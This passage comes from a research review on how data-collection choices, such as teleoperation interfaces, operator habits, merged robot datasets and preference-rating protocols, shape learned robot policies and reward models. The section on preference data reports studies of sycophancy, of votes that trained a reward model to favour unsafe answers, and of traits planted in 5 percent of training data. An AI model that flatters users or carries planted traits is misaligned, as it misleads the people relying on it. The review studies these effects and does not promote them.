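| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

Only the differences on the dynamic tasks were statistically significant. A VR controller transmits a sharp flick of the wrist, while a spacemouse smooths it into an even movement. The devices also failed in different ways. When pulling the paper, VR users often triggered the robot's speed limit, and spacemouse users often triggered the protection against the arm hitting itself.

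Participants always used the VR controller before the spacemouse, so fatigue may have hurt the spacemouse results, although practice should have helped. Ninety-two percent preferred VR, whereas most participants in the study by Li and colleagues found it more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. The two studies used different tasks and control software, so a judgment about VR may not carry over from one lab's setup to another.

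Zhou and colleagues conclude that their VR interface yields better demonstrations. They measured how often people succeeded and how long they took, but they did not record the trajectories or train any policies. Their clearest result for training is that a spacemouse dataset from these participants would contain no pan flips if it included only successful demonstrations, as training datasets usually do.

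### Changing only what the demonstrator sees

What operators see can influence their demonstrations even when the control device stays the same. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices steer a simulated robot hand to place a mug in a box. They randomly assigned each person to one of three displays: a realistic hand, a hand reduced to 11 colored points, or the same points with color only on the thumb and index finger. The policies trained on these demonstrations never received the display, so it could affect them only through the way people moved.

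The researchers trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One type of policy used a 3D scan of the scene and the state of the robot's joints. The other used the positions of the 11 hand points and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy finished within 400 time steps.

| Display during collection | Successful demonstrations out of 600 | Success of scan policy | Success of point policy |
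|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic hand | 320 | 48% | 56% |
| All points colored | 352 | 54% | 54% |
| Only thumb and index finger colored | 441 | 46% | 57% |

The display that produced the most successful demonstrations gave the worst policy when the input was scans and the best when it was points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the display and the policy's inputs together, because a policy can learn only from cues it receives. The 400-step results support this only in part. Switching from scans to points improved the policy by 11.0 percentage points with data from the display that produced the most successful demonstrations, and by almost as much (8.7 percentage points) with data from the realistic display, although those demonstrators had never seen the points. At 200 steps the gains differed more, at 15 and 1 percentage points.

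The study also had only six people per display, and their individual success rates varied widely. The gap between 441 and 320 successes is about 1.6 standard errors, calculated from those rates, so chance in who was assigned to each display could explain it. The researchers repeated the training with five random samples of demonstrations, but all five came from the same six people.

### One operator or several

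*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the standard early study of demonstrators. It compared 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator with 300 from six operators, two of them skilled, two adequate and two inexperienced. On the task of placing a square nut on a peg, a simple policy succeeded 78.7 percent of the time when trained on the single operator's data and 52.7 percent when trained on the larger mixed set. A policy with a memory of earlier moments succeeded 84.0 percent of the time with the single operator's data and 78.0 percent with the mixed set.

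Whether weak demonstrations helped also depended on the policy's design. When Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to 100 from the skilled pair, the simple policy's success rate fell from 58.7 to 46.7 percent, while that of the policy with memory rose from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. These recordings are still used as a benchmark, for example in *RoMAN-Flow* (2026).

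They also expose a weakness of action variance. Belkhale and colleagues calculated it for each pair of operators and trained their own simple policies on the same data, for the nut task and for one that involved moving a can into a bin:

| Operators | Nut: success | Nut: action variance | Nut: length in steps | Can: success | Can: action variance | Can: length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
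| Skilled | 36% | 0.062 | 190 | 56% | 0.066 | 140 |
| Adequate | 12% | 0.099 | 250 | 40% | 0.079 | 180 |
| Inexperienced | 2% | 0.061 | 350 | 22% | 0.063 | 300 |

The inexperienced operators scored slightly better than the skilled ones on action variance. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that the inexperienced pair grasped the nut in different places, a difference in strategy that a measure of single steps can miss. Demonstration length, a much cruder measure, ranked all three pairs correctly on both tasks.

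Mixing demonstrations from different operators can still reduce the performance of newer models. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, trained a large pretrained robot model to stack cubes. It succeeded in 48.6 percent of 72 trials after training on 150 demonstrations from one operator, but in 22.2 percent after training on 50 from each of three. The researchers attributed the drop to differences in the operators' speed, pauses and style.

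Their remedy replaces the usual practice of keeping every third recorded frame. It selects frames so that roughly the same amount happens between each one and the next, where the amount at any moment is

λ_v × speed + λ_a × acceleration

and the two λs are adjustable weights. A pause adds almost nothing, so most of its frames disappear. Slowing down before contact involves acceleration, so those frames remain. The method raised success with the mixed data to 45.8 percent, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it absorbs the differences between operators.

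Their results suggest otherwise, because the method also raised success with the single operator's data, from 48.6 to 72.2 percent. That gain of 23.6 points equals the gain with the mixed data, so mixing operators lowered success by 26.4 points both with and without the correction. Evening out pauses and speed clearly helps, but something else must explain the drop from mixing operators. Operators may have used different strategies, or the additional ones may have been less skilled. Yang and colleagues did not train a policy on each of the three operators' data alone, which would help to separate these explanations.

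### Shortcuts from merged datasets

Developers of large robot models often combine datasets from many labs, each with its own robot, camera position and set of tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied one such collection, Open X-Embodiment, which contains more than a million recordings. They instructed three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task found in only one of the component datasets.

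The cause is similar to that of the labeling tool that always shows the newest model's answers on the left. If one lab films from the side and records only towel tasks, while another films from above and records only can tasks, the camera angle reveals which task comes next. The model can then ignore the instruction. For two equally large datasets with no angles or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measured this link on a scale from 0 to 1 as

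link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of angles and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. With one angle and one task in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle fully determines the task. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third.

To test the idea on a physical robot, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own angle. When they swapped the angles, the model succeeded only 20 percent of the time and often performed the task that had been filmed from that angle in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, eliminated this shortcut and raised success to 75 percent. In a simulation, however, adding variety by increasing the number of angles from 2 to 10 reduced success to zero when each task had its own angle.

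The researchers created the shortcut and then removed it by changing the data, which is strong evidence of a collection effect. The coke example comes close to a fingerprint, since the behavior points to a particular dataset. But Xing and colleagues did not identify which visual cues triggered the behavior in the models trained on the full collection.

Ordinary data cleaning is unlikely to catch such patterns. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) merged 10,207 hours of robot recordings and flagged 135 hours for removal. Their checks test for sudden jumps, extreme values, joint angles that don't match the gripper's position, and commands that don't match the resulting movement. An operator's steady habit, or a camera angle tied to one task, could pass all of these checks.

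### Whether robots inherit a way of moving

The way demonstrations are collected can change how a policy moves without changing how often it succeeds. Two policies may both open a drawer, one in a smooth curve and the other in the straight segments that a spacemouse encourages. Most studies compare only success rates, which don't measure this difference. *TypeTele* (2025), for instance, trained matched policies on data from two systems for controlling a robot hand and treated a higher success rate as the sign of better demonstrations. Li et al. and Yamaguchi et al. calculated the jerkiness of the demonstrations but did not report it for the trained policies. Jerkiness could also be calculated from the policies' test runs without collecting new demonstrations.

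Demonstrators leave recognizable traces in the recordings. In *TRIP-Bag* (2026), each participant brought the arms of a two-armed robot together in a distinct area, and that area shifted for the same person when the equipment stood at a different height. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that a policy may inherit motions that the interface makes awkward. The paper's method lets demonstrators trigger ready-made movements, such as unscrewing, that they cannot perform through the interface. In simulations, adding such movements to existing demonstrations produced better policies. This shows that the interface limits what a policy can do, but not that the policy inherits awkward motions.

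*Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) directly compares the movement of policies trained on demonstrations of a long task in one piece with that of policies trained through a procedure that let users divide the task into segments. The segmented procedure gave smoother policies, with an average jerk score of 8.9 against 10.5, but the scores for the one-piece method had a standard deviation of 10. Both kinds of policy took about 46 seconds to finish the task.

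*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that trained policies often stall where human demonstrators paused or made tiny movements. These tend to be the most delicate moments of a task, so the policy may be copying the hesitation or may not have learned what to do next.

Speed carries over much less. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a policy trained on only the fastest 16,609 of the 74,546 episodes in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. Those episodes ran at 1.5 times the usual pace, but the policy moved only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all of them, rather than the roughly 1.5 times expected if imitation reproduced speed in proportion to the data. One possible explanation is that the fastest episodes mostly show tasks that take little time, not people working quickly, in which case selecting them would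 barely change the speed the policy learns for any given task.

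## Statistical analysis of preference datasets

Researchers can look for effects of the collection procedure in existing preference datasets by recording how the two answers in each pair differ and calculating which differences predict the raters' choices. Retraining a model on different feedback is the most direct way to find these effects, but it requires new ratings or control over training. If raters in one dataset reward jokes and raters in another penalize them, differences in how the datasets were collected may be the reason.

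*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven widely used datasets this way. The table describes the five it examines most closely.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they compared | How they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic | Two chatbot responses | In the helpfulness portion, chose the more helpful one, as if they had written the request |
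| LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to a public website | Two responses, usually from different chatbots | Voted for one |
| PRISM | 1,500 recruited participants | Responses from 21 models | Scored each from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Four responses, most of them written to express diverse values | Chose the best |
| Reddit | Users of the discussion site | Comments written by people | Upvoted |

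Early studies tested features that researchers already suspected mattered. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers tended to be preferred. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. This approach can only find features that someone thinks to test. Movva and colleagues instead use a program to propose the features, and they control for length as a known influence.

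### How the method works

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities:

Pr(p) × Pr(r_A, r_B | p) × Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

Here p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the two responses, and y records which one the rater chose. The middle term determines the measurable preferences, which are the ways the compared responses differ. The last term determines the expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the choice. If both responses in every pair are secular, no number of raters can reveal a preference for religious ones.

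The analysis has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a few features. It has 32 features per dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A shows the feature more, and a negative value means that response B does.
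3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in plain language, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices.

The regression is

P(A wins) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

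where z_j is the value of feature j and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit for an advantage that comes from length. The first three steps need no ratings, so developers can check what a dataset will be able to measure before they pay anyone to label it.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is how often a response wins when it shows more of the feature minus how often it wins when the other response does. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a change of −20 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 40 percent of the time and the other response 60 percent, when the two are the same length.

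The plain-language labels are only approximate. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the check, and the correlation between a description and its feature was 0.33. The features also explain some datasets much better than others. They achieved 93 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF, so they do not capture most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

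As a further check, the researchers compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written. About 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. Wu's experiment with swapped choices is a reason not to rely too heavily on this check, since people readily explained choices they had not made.

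### What raters rewarded in different datasets

On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Refusals therefore won about 35 percent of the time against a response of equal length that did not refuse. In log odds, this is a preference of about 0.64 against refusing, three times the β of 0.2 in the theory section's example. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

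The first feature covers refusals of every kind, so it is not identical to the second. But when Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, paired with responses that complied. LMArena's visitors also preferred sexual content, and this preference persisted after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

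The raters' role is a plausible explanation. Someone who visits a website and asks for an erotic story presumably wants to read one. HH-RLHF's raters were paid workers, and part of that dataset is about harmlessness (HH stands for "helpful and harmless").

To compare datasets, the researchers had a language model judge the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Users on Reddit and LMArena rewarded an informal tone, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM penalized it, in PRISM more heavily than any of the other features. Flippant jokes were also favored on Reddit and LMArena but penalized in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. Raters in most datasets preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting.

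InstructGPT's developers suspected that their labeling instructions had taught the model to hedge too much. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, took 14 points off responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The raters may have just wanted a useful answer, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalize any uncertainty. Movva and colleagues note that this penalty fits earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

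These conflicts matter because developers often combine several preference datasets. Opposite preferences may cancel out, or those in the larger dataset may prevail only because it is larger.

### The same instruction with different responses

PRISM and Community Alignment offer the closest comparison. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start a "values-guided" conversation with a chatbot. PRISM drew responses independently from 21 models at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values".

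As a result, the two datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM's responses differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. On abortion, for example, one response gives information and another declines to discuss it. Community Alignment's responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in content. For instance, they may recommend luxury or budget options, offer practical steps or advice about mindset, or take an optimistic or critical view.

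The features come from the responses alone, so the way people scored the responses is unlikely to explain this contrast. The prompts might explain it, because the two projects recruited participants in different countries and Community Alignment's developers supplied some of the opening prompts.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), which introduced Community Alignment, isolated the effect of the responses. It paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidates: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that one model wrote together with instructions to vary their values. An AI judge chose whichever response better fit a given value, such as tradition or economic security. The researchers tuned models on these choices and used the same judge to compare each tuned model with its original version.

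Fine-tuning on either set of independent samples barely changed the models, which beat their original versions about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The prompts, judge and training methods stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that response sampling limits what a model can learn. However, the judge always favored the same value, so real raters with mixed motives would probably produce smaller effects.

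Independent sampling failed because it rarely offered a choice between values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferred values varied widely within every country. But for a set of everyday prompts, four independently sampled responses included at least one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent when the four were generated together.

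In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although about three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, which the model had likely added because it had to make its responses differ in values. For example, when one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, a candidate response recommended renting clothes for the sake of the environment. A beginner who wanted help building a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Responses that offered cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details also lost 25 points.

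A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. If a chatbot avoided the subject for this reason, its behavior would point to the instruction that produced the candidate responses. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test whether a trained model behaves this way.

### From preferences in the data to behavior in the model

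Researchers tested the effect of LMArena's votes against refusals. They took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the choice in up to 1,000 of them and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models on which guessing earns 25 percent. The paper's summary reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

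The starting score of 8.9 percent is far below chance, so the original votes had trained the reward model to favor unsafe answers. Since the researchers changed only the labels, the experiment shows that these votes caused much of the problem, but not which part of LMArena's procedure led people to vote this way. The researchers also did not use the reward models to tune a chatbot. The votes also feed a public ranking of chatbots, where reversing the same 1,000 choices moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 rating points.

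In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, a public preference dataset. The analysis flagged weaker safeguards, flattery and overly elaborate formatting. As this suggested, a model tuned on Dolci was easier to trick into harmful answers than it had been before preference tuning.

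In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness in the training data. Altering the examples for 5 percent of prompts, at both the imitation and preference stages, was enough for the model to pick up every trait they tried.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Sharma and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence that preference data could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from those comparisons. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a response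 more likely to be preferred.

The link between preference data and model behavior was less clear. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to select answers, two forms of sycophancy declined, but some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed to it. In another test, crowdworkers chose between a response that convincingly agreed with a user's misconception and one that corrected it and explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

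Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) accounts for this in three datasets by using an AI grader to rate each response on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 examples, the grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. The last column of the table below excludes ties.

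| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, HH-RLHF's raters and LMArena's visitors chose the more agreeable one equally often. The gap is larger for HH-RLHF because its paired responses differed in agreeableness more often, so the difference between the two gaps reflects which preferences could be measured, not which ones people expressed. Community Alignment differs from the other two datasets both in how often the responses differed in agreeableness and in how often people chose the more agreeable one.

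The datasets differ most when agreeing with the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on LMArena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points on LMArena and in HH-RLHF, and 4 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people generally reward flattery.

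They suggest that the protocol is part of the reason. An LMArena visitor picks the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may treat the choice as a question about values. This explanation is plausible but untested. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators also favored, by 12 points, responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism.

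### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not express a preference, contrary to the assumption behind all of these analyses. They distinguish four types of rater response and illustrate them with PRISM participants who scored the same model response to the same prompt more than once.

| Type | Meaning | Cases out of 44 | Example and scores from one person |
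|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the task or paid too little attention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
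| Genuine preference | The rating reflects real values or tastes, even if they are still vague | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences as they answer, fix the measurement instrument where it causes artifacts, and train on the genuine preferences.

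The researchers classified 44 cases using their own judgment. They selected only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings. They chose the type partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

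The same greeting may get different scores because people compare it with different responses. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes PRISM's scale as running from least to most preferred, with a score for each candidate response. A person could give a plain greeting a 10 next to warmer ones and a 100 next to a broken reply. This contrast effect would not mean that the person had no preference, but it would still be a problem for anyone who reads the scores as absolute.

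Ghafouri and colleagues' broader estimate for PRISM has a related weakness. They count 136 of 683 pairs of ratings with similar prompts, or 20 percent, as inconsistent. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, and giving different scores to different responses is not inconsistent.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, shows that wording affects ratings. One hundred people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. These individual differences canceled out in two of the pairs, which had nearly identical average ratings, but the averages for the reactor pair were 15 points apart.

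Using the same dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average. If the less consistent ratings were only noise around a shared average, the two halves should have had similar averages.

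There are reasons to doubt the 18.6 percent figure. The consistency measure uses no repeated items, and prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who separates mild prompts from severe ones may look less consistent than someone who gives every prompt on the theme a 95. The filter also discards half the raters, and the simulation draws only five people per prompt, so some verdicts would change even if the discarded half were chosen at random. The paper does not report how many would change in that case. Its appendix counts 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent raters remain and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, with no explanation of how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent.

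Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections:

- Careless workers may be to blame. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predict it, so screening on such traits would not help much.
- Errors may average out across many raters. They point to the 13.2-point gap, but this reply is only as good as their measure of inconsistency.
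- Checking may cost too much. By their estimate, repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 project adds about $250.
- Human ratings may lose importance as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers. They answer that safety training and personalization still depend on human judgment.

Another objection is that the problem may be too rare to affect finished models. The researchers agree that this question is open, and they did not train a reward model on filtered ratings.

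### Why the contrasts are correlations

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Causation matters less for predicting what a model will learn, because a reward model can pick up any feature that predicts the choices. Movva and colleagues' main regression tests one feature at a time, controlling only for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length, refusal and toxicity each had only weak effects in HH-RLHF, but that combinations of features influenced preferences.

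The five datasets differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to trace a preference back to the collection procedure. LMArena and HH-RLHF differ in who judged, whether they were paid, what they asked and which models answered. The Reddit data differ even more, since people wrote the responses. With four varying factors (annotator pool, platform, prompts and response sampling), estimating a separate effect for each, plus a baseline, would use all five data points and leave none to check the estimates against. Showing LMArena's response pairs to paid crowdworkers would separate the effects of the people and their setting from those of the responses, but none of these studies did so.

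Comparisons within a single dataset hold more of the procedure constant. Community Alignment's annotators all used the same format and saw responses generated in the same way. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. The strength of this preference had a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, close to the 0.5 assumed for length in the theory section. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Some preferences also differed by country, education and politics, so a different mix of annotators would probably have produced different data even with the same format and method of generating responses.

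## Statistical analysis of individual workers' influence on datasets

The closest counterpart to an interviewer effect in training data is a single worker's influence on the examples they produce. To detect this influence, researchers need to know who produced each example. They can then check whether a model improves when it is given the worker's identity, or does worse on examples from workers it was not trained on. So far, they have done this with classifiers, reward models and openly available language models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the studies below tested whether a worker's habits carry over into a deployed assistant.

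### Testing a model on workers it has never seen

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets of text written by crowd workers: OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences). In each, a small share of the workers wrote most of the examples, and one person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

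The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, with each worker's identifier added to the input. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

For each dataset, they then formed five groups of five less productive workers. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's examples and tested it on the group's. They compared the results with those from an ordinary random split, in which the same workers can appear in both the training and the test data. The last column of the table shows the range of differences across the five groups.

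| Dataset | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change on unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The test sets were small. The 23-point drop was measured on about 44 questions, so it is roughly ten additional wrong answers. But accuracy fell for all five OpenBookQA groups, which is hard to attribute to chance.

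Some workers may write harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues withheld each of the five most productive workers in turn, then moved 10 to 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the examples were only harder, this should have made little difference. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked something specific to each worker. This could be the worker's style, as the researchers believe, but a worker who wrote several questions about the same fact would produce a similar result.

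A random split can therefore overstate how well a model will do on text from new people. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) includes such a split. Other researchers deliberately train models to reproduce individual habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models that imitate how particular annotators label and explain sentence pairs. But its two datasets have only four annotators each, and the method needs a long record of a person's work.

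### When all workers share a habit

MultiNLI did better on these tests than the other two datasets, but it has a different flaw. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) examines MultiNLI and an older dataset, SNLI. Both test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three new ones: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

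The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the category from the new sentence alone. Without the premise, there is no logical basis for an answer, and always guessing the most common category gives about 35 percent accuracy. The classifier reached 67 percent on SNLI and about 53 percent on MultiNLI.

It could do this because workers used similar shortcuts. To write a true sentence, they often made the premise more general, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. For a false one, they used words such as "nobody" and "never". Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI sentences with at least 12 words were in the "might be true" category.

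The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines used the premise that two dogs were running through a field. The example of a true sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and the example of a possibly true one had puppies running to catch a stick. In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of the true sentences, and purpose clauses became typical of the possibly true ones. This pattern suggests that the instructions influenced workers, but it isn't conclusive, because many of SNLI's premises describe photographs of dogs and outdoor scenes, and there was no comparison group of workers who had seen a different example.

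Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into easy examples, which the simple classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's main test set, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. Shortcuts do not explain the whole gap, because the easy set also includes many sound inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Deleting the easy examples would not fix the data, because if developers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence is not false.

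Developers need to split the data both by worker and into easy and hard examples. A split by worker can reveal habits that differ between people, but it can miss shared ones, because new workers who read the same instructions will probably take the same shortcuts. The design effect misses shared habits for the same reason. The split into easy and hard examples can detect a shared shortcut, but it can't show whether a few productive workers or the whole team produced it.

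### Conflicts between users in reward models

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* applies a split by person to PRISM and Community Alignment. The researchers trained the same small reward model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out different users each time, so that each person's choices were in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. For each pair of answers, they measured memorization as

memorization = average probability of the person's choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

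If the reward model gives a person's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.4 otherwise, memorization is 0.5.

In PRISM, the reward model tended to give middling probabilities to pairs with opinionated answers on divisive political topics, whether or not the pairs were in the training data. It seems to have learned a compromise between users who disagree rather than memorizing each person's choices, which makes sense because its input doesn't include who made the choice. This evidence is tentative because the researchers inferred that users disagreed from the topics of the answers, and they found no such clear pattern in Community Alignment.

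In Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of people with no more than a secondary education unless the models had trained on those people's choices. Almost all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and count the recruitment wave among the artifacts that the models memorized. But almost everyone in the second wave had this level of education, so the effects of the wave and of education can't be distinguished in this data.

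Differences between individuals seem to have mattered less, since memorization varied more among one person's pairs than between people. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, and a smaller check on a model with 3 billion gave similar results. The researchers did not use any of the reward models to tune a chatbot.

### Which annotators a model resembles

Researchers can also start from a finished model and look for the people whose judgments resemble its own. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated online posts from four datasets covering hate speech, offensiveness, unacceptability and violence. The paper focused on "ghost predictions", in which a model gave a post a rating that none of the post's human annotators had chosen.

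They scored how unusual each human rating was according to the model and summarized each person by the three quartiles of these scores. The "ghost annotator" is the same summary for a model's ghost predictions. They then ranked the people who had rated offensiveness by their similarity to the ghost annotator and calculated what share of each demographic group was in the most similar quarter. A group of average similarity would have 25 percent of its members there.

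With ghost annotators built from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the least similar group, at 21 to 22 percent, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania were the most similar, at 28 to 29 percent. The figures were almost identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the text used in the models' initial training, which may underrepresent African perspectives.

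The evidence for this is weak. The least similar group had 169 members, so a share of 21.6 percent means about six fewer people than expected, or roughly one standard error. The agreement between models may also come from the method, because summaries of only three numbers limit how much models can differ. When the researchers built the ghost annotators from the offensiveness dataset itself, the same group's share ranged from 13 to 27 percent, depending on the model.

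Lai and colleagues say their scores measure statistical misalignment, not causal bias. A model can resemble people whose ratings it never learned from, and the study does not connect these annotators to any model's training data. It also does not test proprietary models, which power many popular assistants.

### Adjusting preference tuning for each worker

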